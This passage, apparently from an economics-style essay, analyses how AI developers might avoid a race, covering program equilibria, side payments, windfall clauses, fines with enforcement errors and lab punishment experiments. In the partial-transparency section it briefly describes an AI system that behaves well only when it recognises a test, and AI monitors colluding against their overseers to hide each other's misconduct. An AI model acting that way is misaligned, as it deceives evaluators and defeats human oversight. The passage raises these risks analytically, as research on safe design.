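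A third of the projects failed even under the best version. Contributing was not a dominant strategy in these games, because a group could usually reach 300 without any particular member. With a bonus on all pledges, students tended to wait for others to fill the gap. The typical campaign ran for 110 of its 120 seconds before a single student could profitably have completed it. With the early bonus, this took 58 seconds. Funding rates fell as the sessions went on because students left more of their pledges to the last moment.

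Bonuses can pay for themselves, depending on their design. Assuming that a project raising 300 costs the organiser 273, Cason and colleagues calculate an average return of 15.4 per campaign without bonuses, 3.1 with bonuses on all pledges and 16.4 with bonuses on early pledges. Offering a bonus may also signal that a project is strong. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue that organisers of strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it, and they report an experiment that supports this.

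The students could not break their pledges, because the computer collected the money. Tabarrok's model also assumes that someone enforces the contract. A failure bonus can give rivals a reason to sign a pacing agreement, but it doesn't make them keep it.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises can become circular when each developer will limit its pace only if the other does. Somebody then has to settle whether the conditions are met. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how software could do this. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

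The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both developers submit CliqueBot, both pace and get 6. A developer that submits anything else makes its rival race and gets at most 3. An extra space in one program is enough to make both race, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

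*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a sturdier program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. A developer that always races against this program gets 8 with probability ε and 3 otherwise. Pacing, which gets 6, is at least as good if 3 + 5ε ≤ 6, or 1 − ε ≥ 2/5. This is the threshold for grim trigger in repeated play, with 1 − ε in place of δ. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, but it works in a game played only once.

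A program can also search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for mathematical proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. The theorem applies here because a proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate.

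*A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010), shows that conditional commitments in a two-player game can support the same range of payoffs that repeated play offers to very patient players, while leaving each player free not to commit. The two developers could therefore reach any feasible pair of payoffs of at least 3 each, without needing to be patient. Mutual racing is still one of the possible outcomes.

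Current AI systems can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was correct about 88% of the time, and the models did worse on programs that act partly at random. When language models wrote the programs themselves, the models told to deceive included feints in their code but did not score much better than their opponents.

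### Partial transparency and collusion

Companies and governments have rules that others can read, but the rules rarely determine everything these organizations do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about what their opponents will do. Each program receives a probability for each opponent it might be facing. It cooperates if the probability that it is facing an opponent it would cooperate with reaches a given threshold, called its level of caution.

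Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma with signals about the opponent. They measured transparency from 0, where the signal carries no information, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. With signals based on the programs' behaviour and a caution level of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. At a caution level of 50%, it appeared at 0.14, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, full cooperation took over every time at or above the threshold and never below it.

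The exact thresholds mean little outside this small set of programs. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only (pure-strategy) equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. For the two developers, that means mutual racing. The result applies to a published company policy that managers can quietly override. It also applies to an AI system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, since a rival that sees only the test results cannot respond to what the system does elsewhere.

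Cooperation between programs can be dangerous too. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or criticise one another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means colluding against their overseers. The transparency that helps two developers pace themselves would then help two AI systems hide misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much AI systems can learn about each other. The evidence comes from simple programs, and they leave open how far it applies to large neural networks.

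### Where conditional commitments fail

A contract can forbid only what its drafters can describe. If a pacing agreement limits the computing power used for training, a developer can still race by improving its algorithms. Broader wording, such as a duty to go no faster than safety work allows, would cover algorithmic progress too, but a court would have to decide what it means. Developers' own if-then safety policies, which tie precautions to a model's capabilities, have the same problem.

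The condition also has to be something an enforcer can check. Hints from suppliers or former employees may convince a developer that its rival is racing, yet not be enough to prove it in court. In repeated play, the developer could act on that belief and start racing too. Under a contract that depends on proof, it would have to keep to the slower pace while its rival pulled ahead.

Parties may also renegotiate. In the ten-person example, the organiser may have chosen to require all ten contributions even though the project could go ahead with 100 from any number of people. If one person refuses, the other nine would still gain by paying about 11.1 each. A person who foresees this will refuse, since he expects to gain 15 without paying instead of 5. The organiser therefore has to commit to cancelling the project even if people would still want to pay for it. Treaties that take effect only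 once certain countries have joined require a similar commitment.

The two developers could also release each other from their contract. If a commercial boom raised the payoff from mutual racing to 7 each, both would want to cancel the contract, even if racing endangered everyone else. A contract that protects outsiders needs a third party, such as a regulator, that must consent before the developers can end it.

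Finally, the power to commit can make developers compete to commit first. Suppose one developer irrevocably announces that it will race in every other period if its rival always paces, and in every period otherwise. As in repeated play, the rival would accept an average of 3.5, since it would get only 3 if both always raced. The developer that committed first would average 7, so each would like to be first. If both make this announcement before hearing the other's, neither meets the other's condition, and both race and get 3.

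Moving early also means committing before the dangers are clear. A developer might bind itself to race if its rival does, and then learn that mutual racing is worth 0 instead of 3. If the rival races, the developer would now rather pace and get 1, but it has committed to racing. An escape clause would let it pace, but would also tempt the rival to race first, in the hope of getting 8 when the developer uses the clause.

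## Side payments and shared prizes

A contract can also change what racing is worth while leaving each developer free to race. One way is a side payment, a transfer between parties that depends on what one of them does. Suppose the two developers have each made a binding promise to pay the other 3 if the other paces.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
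| Developer races | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both developers pace, the payments cancel and each keeps its 6. A developer that races alone owes its rival 3 and receives nothing, so it gets 5 instead of 8. The rival gets 1 + 3 = 4, more than the 3 it would get by racing too. Pacing is now the dominant strategy. Any payment above the temptation gain of 2 has the same effect, and no outsider has to put up money.

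Both promises are necessary for both developers to pace. If only developer A has promised to pay 3, developer B paces, but A then gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing, so it races. Both still do better than under mutual racing. If B has made the promise too, A has a good reason to keep its own offer open, because without it B would race and A would get 4 instead of 6.

### Varian's compensation mechanism

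In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed a procedure in which the parties, rather than a regulator, set these payments. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) describes how it works for two players. First, each player commits to an amount it will pay the other for cooperating, without knowing the other's offer. Then both players see the two offers and choose whether to cooperate.

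The offers can be worked out backwards from the second stage, where B will pace if A's offer covers the 2 that B could gain by racing. In the first stage, A therefore wants to offer just enough to make B pace. If both have offered 3, A can cut its offer to 2.5 and B will still pace, which leaves A with 6.5. B can do the same. Under the conditions that Charness and colleagues set out, the only payments that lead to mutual pacing in equilibrium are 2 each.

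If the offers are exactly 2, however, each developer is indifferent between pacing and racing. It gets 6 either way if its rival paces, and 3 either way if its rival races. Mutual pacing then depends on how the developers break the tie. If payments have to be whole numbers, offers of 3 each are also an equilibrium, provided each developer fears that its rival would race if offered only 2.

### Offers that a rival cannot refuse

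In Varian's mechanism, a player can only offer to pay the other for cooperating, and if the other cooperates, it must pay whether or not it cooperated itself. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study binding offers that can depend on both players' actions. They show that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

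The difficulty appears if racing alone yields 9 instead of the 8 in the original payoff table. Mutual pacing still gives the pair the highest total, 12 against 10 when only one races. But A can now gain by promising to pay B 2.1 if B paces while A races. If A races, B then gets 3.1 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it paces. A keeps 9 − 2.1 = 6.9, which is more than the 6 it would get from mutual pacing.

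B cannot prevent this with offers of its own, because A can also promise to return whatever B pays it. Each developer can therefore secure almost 7, but mutual pacing gives them only 12 in total, so it cannot be an equilibrium. With the original payoff of 8, the same offer would bring A just under 6, and mutual pacing would only barely remain an equilibrium.

The problem disappears if an offer needs the other side's acceptance, because A can then ask for money as well as give it. A could propose a contract under which both must pace and B pays A 2.9. B would accept, since 3.1 is better than 3, and A would get 8.9. Even a developer that can dictate the terms prefers mutual pacing, because the total to divide is then 12 instead of 10. The division may be very unequal, though, and two developers that both hold out for the larger share may end up with no contract. *Alternate contracts for side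 payments* finds that letting two players take turns making offers allows more efficiency, of a certain type, than the simultaneous offers in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

### Side payments in the laboratory

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) reports the first experiment with Varian's mechanism in this game. Cooperation rose from 26% without payments to 50% with them, although in theory it should have reached 100%.

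Charness and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the payments that theory predicts cover what a player would gain by defecting against a cooperator but not the larger loss from cooperating alone. The payments therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 144 participants each played 25 rounds with changing partners. A third of them played without payments.

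| | Joint gain from mutual cooperation | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 40 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 20 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The size of the payments also mattered. When a payment only just matched the temptation gain, leaving at least one player indifferent, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower than when both players had a definite reason to cooperate. A developer would therefore probably be making a mistake if it offered its rival exactly 2, as the theory predicts. Players also cooperated more when the two payments were equal. They responded strongly to the payment they stood to receive, but the amount they had promised to pay had no significant effect.

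Conditions were favourable, because the experimenters recruited people with high grades or degrees in mathematics and science, and the computer enforced every payment. Yet in Game 3, even when the payments were consistent with cooperation in equilibrium, both players cooperated only 29% of the time.

In an experiment by Bracht (2010), one player could offer to pay another to cooperate in a version of the trust game, where one person has to rely on another to share the proceeds. When the efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached it two thirds of the time. Concerns about fairness distorted the incentives, and so did crowding out, in which a payment weakens a person's existing motive to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms among language-model agents and found that payment contracts were one of the two most effective.

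Side payments work just as well for firms that want to keep prices high. Charness and colleagues conclude that the law should prohibit side-payment contracts where cooperation between the parties harms society.

### Shrinking the winner's advantage

Paying a developer for pacing requires someone to check whether it has paced. Sharing profits can avoid the need for this check. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* proposes agreements that only transfer rewards, on the grounds that agreements prescribing actions can be harder to specify and enforce.

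Suppose each developer gives the other a fraction τ of its payoff, roughly as it would if each owned that fraction of the other's shares. A developer that races still gains 2, but it keeps only 2(1 − τ) and bears 5τ of the 5 that its rival loses. Racing is therefore the worse choice if 5τ > 2(1 − τ), which means τ is above 2/7, or about 29%. With a 30% exchange, a developer that races alone gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, slightly less than the 6 it would get from pacing.

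In practice the fraction might have to be higher. The payoffs in the example include the value of avoiding an accident, which no shareholder can transfer. Managers may also care less about their company's stake in a rival than about winning. A 30% stake would also give each firm less reason to compete on price and quality.

The winner could also guarantee its rival the right to use the winner's best systems on fair terms. If this raises the rival's payoff by 2.5 and lowers the winner's by 2.5, a developer that races alone gets 5.5 and one that paces alone gets 3.5, so pacing is dominant. But if access lowers the winner's payoff by only 1, a developer that races alone still gets 7, and the temptation to race remains however much the rival benefits. Wider access may also spread a dangerous capability.

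The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that developers have less motive to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even after losing the race. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* quotes the passage.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. The clause was originally meant to distribute the benefits more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack ask whether such a clause would also make a race between developers safer.

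The analysis starts from an earlier model in which each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A firm's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

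Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it with a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the firms. The runner-up gives up only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 25%, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

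The clause makes losing less bad for firms because they also value the causes that receive the money. If firms value a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they win, the example works out as follows.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

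Both firms gain from giving most of the prize away, because otherwise they would probably never enjoy it. To deal with free riders, Bova and colleagues use an assurance contract, in which the clause binds no firm until every firm has signed. They find that before a clear leader emerges, some version of the clause often guarantees full safety and raises every firm's expected payoff. Firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

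The same formulas show when the clause would fail. If two firms are level, neither can maintain any safety unless the winner gives away the entire prize, so a close race requires an almost total pledge. A firm whose lead is larger than e can already maintain full safety and would only lose by signing. If the firms regard the donations as worthless, the clause has no effect on safety, however large the pledge.

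The promise may also be impossible to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their reassuring result about withdrawal covers firms that are still competing. A firm in the example that has already won safely gets 1 by breaking its 79% pledge and 0.84 by honouring it. A trust that already holds part of the firm's shares would be harder to evade than a promise to donate later.

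### Standing aside for a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a more drastic way to end a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

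If the company kept this commitment, the leader could slow down without fear of losing its lead to OpenAI. But a promise to stand aside for whichever rival gets close would also reward getting close quickly, because the rival could then race for 8 instead of 3. The requirement that the rival be safety-conscious is supposed to prevent this, but the charter provides for no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival qualifies when its investors could lose a great deal if it said yes. The clause also doesn't guarantee OpenAI any particular share of the leader's profits. Both sides would have a better reason to comply with a mutual agreement that gave a fixed share to the developer that stands aside and had an independent panel decide when the condition is met.

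### What payments cannot buy

Sharing the prize perfectly would end the contest between developers, but they would still ignore the risk they impose on everyone else, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives as the second cause of excessive speed.

Paying rivals to pace can also encourage them to threaten to race. Suppose a newcomer can spend 1 to look like a serious competitor, and the existing developers pay 2 to every such firm that holds back. Entering is then profitable even for a firm that never meant to build anything. An established rival can also demand a higher payment by exaggerating its temptation gain, which only it knows. Reciprocal payments are less vulnerable to this, because a rival that has to offer as much as it demands gains nothing when both pace. A tax on racing, paid to a third party, gives nobody a reason to make threats.

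Some parties may want something that money cannot replace. In the two-developer example, a developer will pay at most 5 for its rival's restraint, because it gets 6 when both pace and 1 when the rival races alone. If the rival values racing alone at more than 11, it gains more than 5 by racing while the developer paces, and no payment the developer is willing to make will be enough. A state that expects lasting military dominance from winning might well value racing alone that highly. Sharing the profits would not change its mind, because the winner would still hold the military power.

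A windfall may be too far away to influence decisions today. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a shared prize worth 5 in ten years is worth about 1.7 now, less than an immediate gain of 2 from racing. Discounting matters less if the gain from racing is equally distant, since both shrink in the same proportion, but racing also brings developers customers, investment and staff straight away. Exchanging shares has an advantage over a windfall clause because shares have a value today, and their owners feel a change in it long before any windfall arrives.

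## Detection and penalties

Besides rewarding developers for pacing with side payments, an agreement can penalize them for racing. If the threat works, nobody cheats. The penalty of 3 in the opening section was enough to deter the two developers because the enforcer caught every cheat and never punished an honest member. In practice, enforcers miss violations and sometimes punish honest members, and both errors weaken the threat.

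### Fines when the enforcer makes mistakes

Suppose both developers have signed an agreement to pace. An enforcer reviews each of them and imposes a fine F with probability p if the developer has raced and with probability q if it has paced. If its rival paces, a developer expects 6 − qF from pacing and 8 − pF from racing, so it complies if

(p − q)F ≥ 2.

If the rival races, the two payoffs are 1 − qF and 3 − pF, which lead to the same condition. A large enough fine therefore makes pacing the dominant strategy, but no fine deters anyone if the enforcer fines the guilty and the innocent equally often.

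With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the fine must be at least 4. At that level, an honest developer expects to lose 0.4 to mistaken fines, which leaves it with 5.6. If the agreement binds nobody until both have signed, a developer that refuses gets 3, so joining is worthwhile as long as the other costs of membership, such as hosting inspectors and keeping records, are at most 2.6. The minimum fine of 4 assumes that a cheater bears those costs too. If a cheater could save 1 by skipping safety tests, it would gain 3 by cheating, and the fine would have to be at least 6.

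Larger fines deter cheating, but they also deter joining, because even an honest developer expects to pay some. If the other costs of membership are k, joining is worthwhile only if 6 − k − qF ≥ 3, so the fine F can be at most (3 − k)/q. The table shows the range of workable fines when k is 2.

| Chance of a fine: cheater, honest developer | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Honest developer's expected loss at that fine | Largest fine at which joining pays |
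|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 90%, 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 60%, 5% | 3.6 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 60%, 20% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6%, 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 100 |

Halving the rate of mistaken fines helps an honest developer more than raising the detection rate from 60% to 90%. If the rate of mistaken fines rises from 10% to 20%, only a fine of exactly 5 both deters cheating and makes joining worthwhile. Above 20%, no fine can do both.

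In the last row, the enforcer reviews developers a tenth as often and sets a fine ten times as large. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that authorities can spend less on detection if they raise fines in this way. An honest developer's expected loss stays at 0.4, but a fine of 40 might bankrupt it, and a cheater cannot pay more than it owns. If the enforcer can collect at most 3, then p − q has to be at least two thirds. A developer that expects a decisive win may also doubt that anyone will be able to collect the fine afterwards, and one that faces only a small fine can choose to race and pay it.

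Mistakes also make it hard for an enforcer to remain strict. If nine out of ten developers comply, the enforcer in the first row fines an average of 0.9 innocent developers and 0.6 guilty ones, so 60% of its fines are mistakes. If all ten comply, every fine is a mistake. But if the enforcer responds by waiving fines, the developers lose their reason to comply.

The enforcer could pass each fine on to the other developer. Mistaken fines would then cancel out on average, and developers would have the same reason to comply. But each developer would profit from false accusations. If the fine is 4, an accusation that raises the rival's chance of being fined by ten percentage points is worth 0.4 to the accuser.

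### Punishment in the laboratory

Theory predicts that selfish people will not pay to punish others unless they benefit later. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people sharing a resource would pay to punish each other. Each participant divided tokens between a safe investment paying 5 cents per token and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group invested more in it. The group earned the most if everyone limited their investment in the resource, but each member gained by investing more. In some versions, participants could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another member 10 to 80 cents.

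In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) summarised the results for participants who had 25 tokens per round and faced a strong temptation to overuse the resource.

| Rules | Share of maximum earnings | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | same |
| Fines only | 39% | gain wiped out |
| Repeated discussion, no fines | 62% | same |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
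| Fines that the group chose itself | 93% | about 90% |

Participants punished far more than theory predicts, mostly targeting people who had overused the resource. They punished more when the fee for punishing was low and when each cent of it bought a larger fine. A few who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on the most restrained members, whom they suspected of having fined them.

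The last row overstates the benefit of choosing one's own rules. Six groups had the chance to write an agreement, and the four that did broke it only 4% of the time. The two that declined defected 42% of the time and earned 56% of the maximum. But the groups chose whether to write an agreement, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. Everyone in the six groups had also taken part in earlier versions of the experiment.

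In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used groups of four. Each member received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. In half of the rounds, members could then pay to punish each other by reducing the other's earnings. When the groups changed every round, average contributions were about 19% of the tokens without punishment and 58% with it. In groups that stayed together, contributions with punishment rose to around 90%.

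Fehr and Gächter found that people punished free riders heavily even when they could gain nothing from it, and that the penalty grew the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. In the early rounds, punishment cost more than it gained. Participants did not learn who had punished them, which made retaliation difficult. An AI developer that openly punished a rival would not have this protection.

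People may avoid a system of penalties at first even if it would benefit them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group with punishments and rewards and a group with neither. Only about a third initially chose the first group. By the end, more than 90% had joined it and were contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing. Participants could compare the groups' results and switch freely in the next round. AI developers may not have time to see a group with sanctions succeed before deciding whether to join.

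*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the results of a similar game played by students in 16 cities. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston, and they were lower where antisocial punishment was common. In the deterrence formula, antisocial punishment raises q, so the same fine gives less reason to comply. It was also more common in societies with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, but 16 cities are too few to separate these influences from other differences between the cities.

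Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens compared strict penalties with graduated ones, which become harsher for repeat offenders. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, according to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*, but there was only partial evidence that groups do better with penalties they have chosen themselves. Graduated penalties also help when the enforcer makes mistakes, because a single error does little harm to an honest member. They suit AI developers less well if a first violation could decide the race.

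A weakly enforced rule can do worse than no rule. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had villagers in rural Colombia decide how much time to spend gathering wood from a shared forest. In five villages, the experimenters set a limit and inspected each person with a probability of 1 in 16 per round. In five others, they set no limit and let people talk. The villagers under the limit took more from the forest. This suggests that discussion worked better than light inspection, though it doesn't show how discussion and serious inspection would work together.

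### Who pays to punish

Suppose a developer can impose a loss of 3 on a rival that has raced, at a loss of 1 to itself. The threat would deter racing, but once the rival has raced, the developer gains nothing by carrying it out and loses another 1. In a larger group, each member would rather let somebody else do the punishing. Social scientists call a member who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider.

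Anger motivated some of the laboratory participants to punish, but a company's directors have to justify the expense of punishing to shareholders. In repeated play, the punisher can profit from the punishment, as the wronged developer does during the cheater's one-period penance. If punishing costs the punisher money, the group may have to punish members who fail to punish, and then someone has to enforce that rule too.

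The group can instead fund enforcement through membership fees, which each member pays before knowing who will cheat. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), Sigmund and colleagues modelled people who copied whatever strategy was earning the most. These populations settled on a jointly funded enforcer if it also penalised people who contributed to the common project but not to the enforcer. Without that penalty, they tended to rely on individuals punishing each other, which was less stable.

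An outside party may also have its own reasons to enforce the rules. An insurer that pays for accidents can profit by inspecting its customers and charging careless ones more. A regulator can pay its inspectors from taxes or compulsory fees, but it needs political support to use its powers.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt codes of environmental and safety practice. At first, companies assessed their own progress, and the association had no set penalties for those that fell short.

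King and Lenox (2000) used government records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members, and companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Because companies chose whether to join, the study cannot establish that membership slowed their progress. It also did not include companies that faced sanctions under the same codes, so it cannot measure what effect penalties would have had.

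Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger partly addressed the first problem by adjusting statistically for the choice to join. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001, the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. They also estimated that it reduced industrial accidents by about 69%. This may be because an accident destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A code without penalties may help companies do what already benefits them, such as learning to prevent accidents, without reducing the harm they cause to others.

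The American nuclear industry built a much stricter system after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, when electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the results privately with the utilities' chief executives, so those whose plants do poorly are embarrassed in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can close a plant.

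The political scientist Joseph Rees describes this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant would threaten them all. But peer pressure had limits, and INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a severe letter about its management, and the president resigned soon afterwards. In this case, INPO's expertise and private criticism became effective once the regulator had shut the plant.

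The safety record of American reactors improved greatly in the following years. Rees's case study explains how INPO could have contributed, but it cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period.

In terms of the deterrence condition, INPO made poor practice more likely to be discovered, and the insurer and the NRC supplied the penalties. The early Responsible Care programme had little of either. But enforcement was not the only difference between the industries. Most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one. AI developers compete directly and would have more to gain by cheating. They would also have to let engineers from rival companies see their most valuable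 secrets, or find inspectors who work for none of them.

### Penalties only for those who promise

Penalising all unsafe development could prevent some risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalising only developers that promised to be safe and broke the promise. It tests the idea in a model where developers race in pairs for a large prize and gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

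Precautions cost a little and slow a developer down. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast, where s is more than 1, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets there s times as fast, and each of them keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Being unsafe is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − r) is more than 1. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this holds whenever r is below one third.

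An individual developer has a stronger reason to take risks. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, the unsafe developer wins three times as much on average, and s times as fast. Developers therefore move towards safety only if 3s(1 − r) is less than 1. When s = 1.5, this requires the risk r to be above 78%.

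Between 33% and 78%, the two developers would do better if both were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe, so they need a rule that enforces safety. Below 33%, such a rule makes both worse off, and above 78% it is unnecessary.

Punishment in the model slows the violator down. In one case, it reduces the violator's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. A violator moving at 1.5 drops to 0.5 and the punisher drops from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster. In another case, punishment reduces both speeds by 1, so the punisher stops.

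When developers punish all unsafe behaviour and lose little by doing so, safety becomes common even at low risks, where both developers would gain from being unsafe. When punishing others sets them back a lot, unsafe behaviour remains common in much of the middle range of risk. Limiting punishment to broken promises reduces both problems. At low risks, most developers refuse to promise anything and openly take risks. In the lower part of the middle range, most promise to be safe, keep the promise and punish those who break it. At higher risks, most are safe without making any promise.

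This works because developers that are willing to commit still race against anyone who refuses, so nobody can exploit them by staying out. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution handles punishment, which also removes second-order free riders, the developers that cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

The favourable result depends heavily on counting only the developers' own gains. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but harms nobody else, which is why a 30% risk can be worth taking. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety would be better for society at much lower risks, but developers could still escape any penalty by refusing to promise. A voluntary system would then permit the risks that the public most wants to stop.

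The model also assumes that developers always recognise a broken promise and never punish an honest partner, so p is 1 and q is 0. Developers meet in pairs, and their strategies spread through a population of 100, far more than the number of leading AI developers. Han and colleagues note that with more participants in each race, the range in which developers choose safety unaided disappears. Penalties would then be needed in more cases.

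### How a low safety standard can reduce safety

Even perfect enforcement can backfire if the law sets the wrong standard or applies it to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. Each invests in the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The regulation is "weak" in that the law requires little safety, but both companies always comply or leave the market.

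In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product adds 1 to revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, the point at which the cost of slightly more safety equals the company's half of the revenue it would add. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a net 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety.

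Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The general-purpose developer moves first and knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to add 0.4, and the developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 without spending anything. This is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing in safety, and the level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

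The same thing happens at any required level between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and above 0.5 the law increases safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some low standard reduces safety whenever costs have this quadratic form and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares does not prevent this. It never happens if the law applies only to the general-purpose developer.

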